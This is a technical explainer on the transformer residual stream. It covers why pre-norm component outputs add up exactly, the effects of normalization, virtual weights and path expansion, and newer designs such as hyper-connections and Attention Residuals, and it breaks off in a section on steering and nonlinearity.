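# Linearity of the transformer residual stream and the accuracy of linear reconstructions of activations

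## What the residual stream is

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. The vector initially represents only the token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token. This running vector is the residual stream. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, rely on these additions. If an activation (any vector the model produces between input and output) is a sum, they can study its parts separately.

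The name "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper on reverse-engineering small transformers. The paper traces the design back to highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, and to the residual networks (ResNets) that followed. In all of these, a layer can adjust a vector instead of replacing it. The paper also notes that ResNets have nonlinear functions on the stream or at the point where layers access it, whereas transformers have neither, apart from normalization. Many researchers call the same vectors "embeddings", a word Elhage and colleagues avoid partly because they think the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens too.

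### One token through the model

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example prompt "Thanks for all the", with "fish" as a candidate for the next word. The token to trace through the model is the last one, "the". The model is a decoder, which predicts each token from the tokens to its left.

The model first looks up the vector for "the" in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The width $d$ was 512 in the original transformer of 2017. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this width the residual stream dimension and gives it as 2,880 for both of the open models it describes. Some models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Others, including the gpt-oss models, bring in position inside the attention layers instead. In both cases,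 the result is the starting vector $x_i^0$, where $i$ is the token's position (4 for "the").

Then come $L$ layers, each of which updates the stream twice:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\big(\text{Norm}(x_1^{l-1}), \dots, \text{Norm}(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l\big(\text{Norm}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\big)$$

The index $l$ counts the layers from 1 to $L$. The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ is the stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $x_i^{\text{mid},l}$ is the stream halfway through the layer, and $x_i^l$ is the stream as it leaves. $\text{Attn}^l$ is the attention layer, the only place where information passes between positions. $\text{MLP}^l$ is a multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. $\text{Norm}$ rescales a vector before $\text{Attn}^l$ or $\text{MLP}^l$ uses it, and each of the two norms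 in a layer has its own learned parameters. The notation follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which omits $\text{Norm}$ from these two formulas. The vectors on either side of a plus sign all have length $d$, so they can be added.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and its output is the sum of theirs. Write $z_j$ for the normalized stream vector at position $j$. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and computes

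$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j .$$

The first formula gives the attention weights. The head takes the dot product of a "query" vector made from the current token with a "key" vector made from each token up to and including the current one. It divides each dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of these vectors (64 in the original transformer). The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. In the second formula, the head multiplies every $z_j$ by the same fixed matrices and takes the weighted sum. If the weights on "Thanks", "for", "all" and "the" were 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, $h_4$ would be 0.7 times the transformed vector of "all" plus 0.1 times each of the others.

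The MLP layer is also a sum, this time over neurons. Neuron $u$ takes a dot product of the normalized stream vector $z$ with its own input weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the resulting single number through a nonlinear function $g$. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by what comes out:

$$m_u = g\big(w_u^{\text{in}} \cdot z + b_u\big), \qquad \text{MLP}(z) = \sum_u m_u\, w_u^{\text{out}} + b .$$

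The original choice for $g$ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron whose dot product and bias sum to 2 therefore adds twice its output vector to the stream, and one whose sum is −2 adds nothing. There are usually more neurons than stream dimensions (2,048 against 512 in the original transformer). In the more recent gpt-oss models, each neuron has a gate, which is a second dot product. The model applies a nonlinearity to one of the two dot products and then multiplies them together. These models also replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", a set of separate MLPs (128 in the larger model). For each token, a small router picks four of them and weights their outputs. The result is still one vector of length $d$, which the model adds to the stream.

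Embeddings, attention heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons and biases all contribute vectors to the residual stream, and any of them can be called a "component". The stream at a given depth is the embedding plus everything that other components have added so far.

After layer $L$ the model normalizes the vector one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

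$$u = W_U\, \text{Norm}(x_i^L), \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}(u).$$

The entries of $u$ are the logits, one score per possible next token. The logit of "fish" is the dot product of the row for "fish" with the normalized final vector. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The training text supplies the token $y$ that actually came next, and the cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigned to $y$. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss would be 0.41 if the first token was correct and 2.41 if the third was. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a very large body of text.

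### Normalization, and where it sits

The $\text{Norm}$ in these formulas is one of two functions. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, is the older:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

The number $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the mean:

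$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2} .$$

They dropped the centring to reduce running time, because they suspected that LayerNorm's benefit came mainly from the rescaling. In their experiments, RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's performance and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. When the entries of $x$ average to zero, the two functions are the same apart from $\beta$. The Llama 2 and gpt-oss models use RMSNorm.

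LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide by a number that depends on the input. If $x = (1, 7)$, with $\gamma$ set to ones and $\beta$ to zeros, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (−1, 1). The root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the input to (2, 14) doubles both divisors, so the outputs stay the same. When a component adds to the stream, it changes the divisor for everything else in it, which causes much of the difficulty of assigning credit to components.

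The layout described so far, in which each layer normalizes its input and adds its raw output directly to the stream, is called pre-norm. The original transformer was post-norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines post-norm as $\text{Norm}(x + f(x))$ and pre-norm as $x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$, where $f$ is an attention or MLP layer. The difference matters for decomposing the stream, because each component's vector stays in a pre-norm stream as the component produced it, while every layer in a post-norm model rescales everything accumulated up to that point.

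Model builders switched from post-norm to pre-norm because it made training easier, and the additive stream that interpretability researchers got was a by-product. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that post-norm models start training with large gradients near the output, so they need a "warm-up" in which the step size grows slowly from almost nothing. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimizer scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without the warm-up and around 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without the warm-up.

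Pre-norm remains the usual layout, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as the placement that modern models use. There are exceptions, some recent enough to affect current models. The mildest is Peri-LN, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes as recently adopted. It normalizes a layer's output as well as its input. The stream is still a plain sum, but of normalized outputs instead of raw ones.

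Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, changes more. In a plain stream every output has a weight of one, and since the vector tends to grow with depth, the share of any single layer shrinks. The Kimi team's remedy, in the formulation of *Depth Memory* (2026), is to build the input to layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$ (attention and MLP layers count separately here), and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax over the earlier layers. Each layer has its own set of weights, and the model computes them afresh for every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that uses a cheaper version. It groups layers into blocks of eight, adds outputs in the ordinary way within a block, and applies the softmax weights to the block totals.

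*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another departure, which widens the stream. Instead of one vector per token the model keeps $n$ of them, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ blends the rows into a single input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the rows, and $B_l$ mixes the rows with one another. With one row and all three set to 1, this reduces to the plain update. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps the signal from growing too large over many layers. On any one input, a layer still receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, as it does with Attention Residuals, but the weights vary with the input because the model computes $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ partly from $X_l$. Analyses written for the plain stream apply to such models only if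 they account for these weights.

### Linear, affine and additive

People often call the residual stream "linear", a word that covers several distinct properties. The weakest is that the stream is a sum. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, the embedding is (1, 2), an attention layer adds (3, −1) and an MLP layer adds (0, 4). The stream is then (4, 5). An additive decomposition is an activation written as a sum of the vectors that components added on one input.

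A linear map is a function $f$ with $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$ for all vectors $x$ and $y$ and all numbers $a$ and $b$. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is the standard case. For example, the linear function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ gives 8, 3 and 12 on the three vectors above, and it gives the sum of these values, 23, on their total, (4, 5). A readout is a fixed linear function of an activation, so applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results.

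An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, such as $g(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 10$. Applied to the total, it gives 33. Applied to the three parts separately, it gives 18, 13 and 22, which add up to 53 because the constant is added three times instead of once. Counting the constant once, as a separate part, corrects the sum.

A sum need not be linear in the variables that determine its parts. For example, doubling $x$ from 3 to 6 raises $x + x^2$ from 12 to 42, not 24. The residual stream is also a sum, but attention heads use a softmax and MLP layers use a nonlinear function $g$, so doubling the embedding will not in general double their outputs.

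How much one can learn by splitting an activation therefore depends on whether the parts add up exactly to the activation that the model computed. For methods that only approximate an activation by a short sum of learned directions, it also depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. If a method returned (4, 4.5) for the stream vector (4, 5), its reconstruction error, the activation minus the reconstruction, would be (0, 0.5). The readout $f$ would then be 21.5 instead of 23, but a readout that used only the first coordinate would still be exactly right.

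## Why the components of the stream add

In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream is the sum of the vectors that its components output. This follows from the design, whatever the layers have learned to compute. We can show this by unrolling the layer updates into a single sum, splitting each layer's output into smaller parts, and then applying a readout.

### From one update to the whole sum

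Run the model on a text and record what each layer outputs at one position. Write $a^l$ for the vector from attention layer $l$ and $m^l$ for the vector from MLP layer $l$. The two updates in layer $l$ combine into

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l .$$

The same equation holds one layer earlier, so $x^{l-1}$ equals $x^{l-2} + a^{l-1} + m^{l-1}$. Substituting repeatedly until only the embedding $x^0$ is left gives

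$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right).$$

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper on modifying the stream, gives the same expansion for residual networks in general. It calls the unchanged copy of the earlier vector the "identity mapping" and links this mapping to stable training.

The derivation uses only addition, so it holds whatever functions the layers compute. However, the vectors are recorded from a single input, so we cannot use the equation to predict how later terms would change if an earlier one did.

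### Heads, source tokens and neurons

Standard code does not compute an attention layer as a sum over heads. Each head $h$ produces a short result vector $r^h$, the weighted sum of its value vectors $W_V z_j$. The code stacks these results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut this matrix into blocks, one per head:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r^h .$$

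Suppose two attention heads produce the single numbers 2 and 1, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (2, 3). Multiplying the matrix by the stacked results, (2, 1), gives (4, 3). Multiplying each column by its head's result gives (2, 0) and (2, 3), which also add up to (4, 3). Programmers prefer to stack the results because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

If a head adds a constant bias $b_V$ to every value vector, its output gains the term $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O b_V$. The attention weights sum to one, so this term equals $W_O b_V$, the same vector on every input. One can count this term as part of the head's output or move it into the layer's output bias.

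A head's vector splits further by source token, since it is the sum of the vectors $a_{ij} W_O W_V z_j$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ alone is a poor measure of how much each token contributes. A weight of 0.7 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. They note that a head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts its weight on some default token, whose value vector is small. "Source token" here means a position in the text. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "all" may hold information about "Thanks" and "for", which the split does not separate.

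The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons, as Ferrando and colleagues show. This also holds with gating, because a gated neuron still has a single activation. In a mixture of experts, the sum includes only the selected experts' neurons, and the router's weight for each expert also multiplies its neurons' activations.

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how many terms this produces. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its final stream vector is the sum of

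- 2 embeddings (one for the token and one for its position),
- 144 attention heads,
- 12 MLP layers, with their biases included, and
- 12 attention output biases.

That makes 170 vectors of length 768. Splitting each MLP layer into its 3,072 neurons would replace 12 terms with 36,864 neuron terms and 12 biases. Splitting the heads by source token would give 144,000 vectors at the thousandth position of a text.

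### What a readout does with the sum

Because a readout is linear, its value is the sum of the components' contributions. The table gives an example with an embedding, two heads and an MLP layer. A readout with weights (1, 1) adds a vector's two coordinates, and one with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first.

| Component | Vector | Share with weights (1, 1) | Share with weights (1, −1) |
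|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Head 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Head 2 and the MLP each have a share of zero in the first readout but nonzero shares in the second. A share of zero therefore means only that the component's vector adds nothing to that particular readout. If the readout has a constant, as many probes do, the constant is a separate share.

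Ferrando and colleagues apply the same step to logits by multiplying each component's vector by the unembedding matrix. Their formula leaves out the final normalization. The divisor in that normalization depends on all the components together, so methods that attribute logits this way hold it fixed.

Shares can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads remove information that earlier layers added. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they detect a vector and add its negative. If one component adds (5, 0) and a later one adds (−5, 0), both have large shares in a readout of the first coordinate, though together they add nothing to the final stream.

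The decomposition also works for image models. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) ran 80,000 ImageNet pictures through several vision transformers and recorded the output of every head. In early layers, a typical head's outputs lay close to a flat subspace, and a single direction explained around half of their variance. In late layers, a single direction explained only about 10 percent, and the outputs lay on more curved surfaces. The outputs of different heads can therefore add exactly even when each head's outputs, across many images, do not lie close to a flat subspace. Separating the output by head was also useful in models that match images with text, where some heads or groups of heads fitted a textual attribute better than the complete output did.

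### Checking the sum on a real model

To check a decomposition of the stream at a given depth, one saves every component's vector during a run, adds the vectors and compares the sum with the stored stream vector. The usual measure is the length of the difference divided by the length of the stored vector. A large difference points to a bookkeeping error, such as a forgotten bias or a vector saved after normalization instead of before it.

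Some difference will remain in any case, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic (float32), numbers have 24 binary digits, and rounding changes them by at most 6 parts in 100 million. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 has 11 binary digits and a maximum rounding error of about 0.05 percent. Bfloat16 has 8 digits and a maximum error of about 0.4 percent, but it covers a much wider range of magnitudes. These errors arise at every addition, and GPT-2 small makes 24 additions to the stream after the embeddings.

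Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Just above 256, the numbers that bfloat16 can represent are 2 apart. If a stream coordinate is 256 and a component adds 1, the sum of 257 rounds back to 256, and a second component that adds 1 has no effect either. Adding the two components to each other first gives 2, and the total is 258. An analyst who sums the same vectors in a different order from the model can therefore get a slightly different answer.

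In float32, the two versions of the sum should agree to several digits unless large terms nearly cancel. Otherwise, a discrepancy of one percent indicates a mistake. In bfloat16, a discrepancy of that size may be only rounding error, which could also hide a small missing term. The format matters for current models because the code that Xie and colleagues describe keeps the stream in bfloat16 and the coefficients that mix it in float32. To make the sum exact, one can include the rounding difference as an extra term.

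### Other ways to divide the same vector

A successful check confirms the total but not how it was divided. For example, the vector (1, 2) is the sum of (10, 0) and (−9, 2), and of infinitely many other pairs. The split into components differs from the others because the model computes those particular vectors, but this does not determine the split in every case.

GPT-2 adds a token embedding and a position embedding before the first layer. If we add 5 to the first coordinate of every token embedding and subtract 5 from the first coordinate of every position embedding, their sum stays the same, so the model's later computation does not change. In a readout of the first coordinate, however, the token's share rises by 5 and the position's share falls by 5. Only their combined share does not depend on this arbitrary choice. Value biases raise the same problem, since their constant vector can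 count as part of a head or as part of the layer's output bias.

We can avoid this problem by comparing two inputs. If we replace one token with another at the same position, the constant (5, 0) cancels, so the change in the token's share is the same under both accounts.

### Weights between distant layers

Elhage and colleagues concluded from additivity, among other things, that layers can be connected directly even when they are not neighbours. A later layer first multiplies the stream by a matrix, which acts on each earlier term separately. Suppose an early neuron has the output vector (1, 2) and a much later neuron has the input weights (3, −1). Their dot product is 3 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 1, so each unit of activation in the early neuron adds 1 to the input of the later one, ignoring the later layer's normalization.

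For whole layers, the corresponding matrix is the product

$$W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\, W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}},$$

and Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. They are not parameters of the model, but anyone who has the parameters can compute them without running it. The layers in between do not change the product, although they may add vectors that cancel its effect. An attention layer has three input matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$), so it has three sets of virtual weights with every earlier layer.

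Elhage and colleagues used such products to measure which heads in a two-layer model build on one another. They divided the size of each product by the sizes of the separate matrices and compared this with the same ratio for random matrices. They found a strong link between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and the model's "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported that a software bug had affected the diagram of these links. In the corrected version, the main link remains, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

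### No preferred coordinates

It also follows that the coordinates of the stream have no special status. If we rotate every vector in the stream and make the compensating adjustment to every matrix that reads the stream, all dot products stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour. For example, a 90-degree rotation turns the stream vector (1, 2) into (−2, 1) and the readout weights (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The readout is 3 before and after the rotation.

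In a pre-norm model, we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it without changing the output, even with normalization. A rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, and the learned scaling $\gamma$ can be moved into the matrix that follows. Rotating the list of neuron activations before applying the function $g$ would change the results, because $g$ acts on each neuron's number separately. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it can make sense to interpret a single neuron, but not a single coordinate of the stream. For additive decompositions, the direction and size of a component's vector therefore matter, not which coordinates happen to be large.

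### Expanding the model into paths

Additivity also allows a finer decomposition in models that have attention layers but no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues run such a model, save its attention weights, and then treat those weights as constants. This removes the softmax, so each head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them. If normalization is also left out, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

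Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for token $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_E$ be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at position $i$ are

$$u_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j .$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow it. Each remaining term describes how an earlier token changes the prediction when a head attends to it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ has 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of an earlier token and a possible next token.

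Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain odd predictions. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the current token ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", while what the head then adds depends only on "keep".

With two attention layers, write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for what each layer does to the stream once the attention weights are fixed. Each layer keeps its input and adds something to it, so together they perform

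$$(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1) = 1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1 .$$

If $H_1$ doubled a number, $H_2$ tripled it, and each output were added to the stream, an input of 1 would become 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 9 = 12. This total is also 1 + 2 + 3 + 6, where the last term stands for paths through two heads. The first head moves information from one position to a second, and the next head moves it on to a third, so the pair acts like a single additional head. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs "virtual attention heads".

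To find out how much these pairs matter, they ran the model several times with the saved attention weights in place:

1. In one run, they kept every head's output out of the stream but saved it. The loss in this run reflects only the direct path from embedding to logits.
2. In the next run, they added the outputs saved in the first run instead of the new ones, which brought in the paths through one head.
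3. A further run, with the outputs saved in the second, brought in the paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the longer paths contribute. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the paths through two heads, called virtual heads, contributed little. First-layer heads also affect where second-layer heads attend, but the saved attention weights hold that influence fixed, so the result does not show that the heads work independently. It may also not carry over to bigger models, where they expect that virtual heads could be much more important.

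The number of paths is a practical obstacle in deeper models. If each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through any one of them or skip the layer, so two layers have 13² = 169 paths, and 12 layers have about 23 trillion. The number of components grows only in proportion to depth.

MLPs are a more basic obstacle to path expansion, because applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally doesn't give the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. If a ReLU neuron receives 2 from one path and −3 from another, its activation is 0, but applying the ReLU to each path separately and adding the results would give 2. One can still expand the paths leading to a neuron's input and trace its output vector onwards, but one cannot expand paths through the neuron itself.

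### Post-norm models

All these results assume the pre-norm update. In a post-norm model, normalization acts on the stream itself. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, and writing $F_l$ for the output of layer $l$, the update is

$$x^l = \text{Norm}\left(x^{l-1} + F_l\right).$$

Each step divides everything accumulated so far by a number $\sigma_l$. If we leave out the learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of LayerNorm and write $P$ for the subtraction of the mean, unrolling the recursion over $L$ such layers gives

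$$x^L = P\left(\frac{x^0}{\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_L} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{F_l}{\sigma_l \cdots \sigma_L}\right).$$

The final vector is still a weighted sum of the components. With three layers and divisors that all equal 2, it contains an eighth of the embedding, an eighth of the first layer's output, a quarter of the second's and half of the third's. The divisors vary with the input, so one has to record them in each run. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, use a formula of this kind, in which each component has a coefficient that depends on the text. They apply it mainly to RoBERTa, a post-norm model. If the entries of $\gamma$ differ, as they generally do after training, the coefficients are matrices instead of single numbers.

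The learned scaling also removes the freedom to rotate the stream. In a post-norm model, $\gamma$ multiplies the stream coordinate by coordinate and the next layer adds its output to the result, so $\gamma$ can no longer be moved into a neighbouring matrix. This may help explain a result from Kuznetsov and colleagues, which suggests that single coordinates carry meaning in RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on the model's final vectors to recognize AI-written text. Deleting selected coordinates made the classifiers significantly better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but deleting principal components, which are directions computed from the data, made no significant difference.

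BERT is post-norm too, but the designs from 2025 and 2026 discussed below all normalize before each layer.

### Models that also normalize layer outputs

Google's Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025) apply RMSNorm both before and after each layer:

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \text{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(F_l(\text{Norm}_{\text{in}}(x^{l-1}))\big).$$

As with Peri-LN, the stream is a plain sum. One can still split an attention layer's normalized output into heads by dividing each head's vector by the recorded divisor and multiplying it by $\gamma$.

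The heads in a layer now affect the size of one another's terms. The two heads in the table have vectors (0, 2) and (1, −1), which sum to (1, 1). The root mean square of that sum is 1, so if every entry of $\gamma$ is 1, the layer adds both vectors to the stream unchanged. If we remove the second head, the sum is (0, 2), its root mean square is about 1.41, and the layer adds about (0, 1.41). The first head's contribution has shrunk by almost a third, although the head computed the same vector as before. In an ordinary pre-norm model it would still add (0, 2).

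### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, are the basis of the widened stream in DeepSeek's V4 models and typically use four rows. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version, mHC, has the same update, $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$, in which $B_l$ mixes the rows of the stream and $C_l$ distributes a layer's output over them. Numbering the layers from 0 and writing $F_l$ for the output of layer $l$, the stream after $L$ layers is

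$$X_L = B_{L-1} \cdots B_0\, X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} B_{L-1} \cdots B_{l+1}\, C_l F_l .$$

Each row is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs. Suppose there are two rows and a layer's output enters them with weights 1 and 0.5. If the next layer's $B$ makes each new row from 90 percent of that row's old value and 10 percent of the other row's, the weights become 0.95 and 0.55. The contribution of a head or neuron inside the layer has the same weights as the layer's full output.

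The original version does not limit the entries of $B_l$. Xie and colleagues trained a model of this type with 27 billion parameters and found that the factor by which the accumulated mixing could amplify a signal peaked at about 3,000, compared with 1 in a plain stream. mHC addresses this with the constraint on $B_l$ that the V4 models use. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves a component's contribution between rows without changing its total weight. In the example, the weights add up to 1.5 both before and after mixing. The average of the rows is then a sum in which each layer's weight depends only on its own $C_l$.

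In practice this holds only approximately. To compute $B_l$, the model alternately rescales the columns and rows of a positive matrix and stops after 20 rounds. *KromHC* (2026), which proposes an alternative construction, notes that mHC therefore does not guarantee sums of exactly one. Each round ends with the rows, so the rows should sum to one almost exactly, and any remaining error is in the column sums. Xie and colleagues observed small deviations for single layers and a maximum factor of about 1.6 across many layers. Analysts can record the matrices that the model actually used, so they do not need to assume that the sums are exact.

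The constraints on $C_l$ also help with attribution. The entries of $C_l$ lie between 0 and 2, and those of $B_l$ are never negative, so mixing can weaken a component's vector or spread it over the rows but cannot reverse its sign.

Both models in DeepSeek's V4 series use mHC. *DeepSeek-V4* lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash at 284 billion. Departing from a plain sum seems to improve performance. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of hyper-connections one at a time, mixing the rows accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

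### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team at Moonshot, replaces the running total with a weighted sum. The input to layer $l$ is $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$, where the $v_i$ are the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers.

In the table's example, the two heads form one attention layer with output (1, 1). If a later layer weights the embedding by 0.2, the attention layer by 0.5 and the MLP by 0.3, its input is (0.4, 0.8). The readout with weights (1, 1) is then 1.2 instead of 3. The embedding contributes 0.2, the first head contributes 1, and the second head and the MLP each contribute 0.

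This sum is as exact as the plain one, but it applies to only one layer, because the next layer has its own weights. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that in a plain stream, a layer's output equals the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. With Attention Residuals, subtracting one layer's input from the next doesn't isolate the output, because all the weights have changed too, so one has to save each output directly.

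The weights have the form

$$\alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{k<l} \exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_k)\big)},$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector that does not depend on the text. Normalization removes the length of $v_i$, so the weight depends on an output's direction and not on its size. If we alter one head, its layer's output may point in a new direction, which changes the weight of that layer and, through the denominator, the weights of all the others.

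In the version that *Delta Attention Residuals* describes, each $q_l$ starts at zero, so all the weights are equal and each layer's input is the average of the earlier outputs. This average is the plain sum scaled down, and the layer removes the difference in scale when it normalizes its input. At the start of training, each layer therefore gets essentially the same normalized input as it would in a plain stream. The model learns any departure from equal weights during training.

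*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the full version has to keep every earlier output in memory, while the block version stores only block totals. Components in the same completed block then share one weight, so within the block they still combine as a plain sum. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, each block of eight consists of four attention layers and four mixture-of-experts layers.

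The most prominent model with this design is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model's weights on July 27, 2026, and that K3 uses no positional embeddings, so its sum starts from the token embedding alone.

Virtual weights need an extra factor in these newer designs. In a plain stream, the link between an early neuron and a later one is the dot product of two fixed vectors, up to normalization. With Attention Residuals, this dot product is multiplied by the weight that the later layer gives to the early one. With hyper-connections, the factor is the product of the later layer's $A$, the $B$ matrices in between and the early layer's $C$. In both cases the factor varies from token to token, so the parameters alone no longer determine how strongly two distant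 layers are connected.

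## What the stream is not linear in

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", meaning that layers read from the stream and write to it through matrix multiplications. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to this description in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He agrees that the stream is a sum of layer outputs, each with a weight of one, but argues that it is not otherwise linear in any way that would help us predict how the model behaves when someone changes the stream.

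### Adding a vector

Researchers change the stream all the time. In "steering", for example, they add a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer $q$ to push the model towards a certain behaviour. Write $F_l$ for the combined attention and MLP output of layer $l$ in the original run, and $F'_l$ for its output after the change. Since both final vectors are sums, we can subtract one from the other:

$$x'^L - x^L = v + \sum_{l>q} \left(F'_l - F_l\right).$$

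Each later layer now receives a different input, so its output changes too. If the later layers' outputs stayed the same, the final change would be exactly $v$. Hewitt lists three reasons the outputs change in complicated ways: the MLP's nonlinear function, normalization, and attention, which brings in information from other positions. He thinks the first two matter most.

A one-dimensional stream is enough to show the problem. Suppose its value is $h$ and one later layer adds $-\text{ReLU}(h)$. The layer cancels $h$ if it is positive and adds nothing if it is negative. The table shows what happens when we add 2 to $h$.

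| $h$ | Final value | $h$ after adding 2 | New final value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

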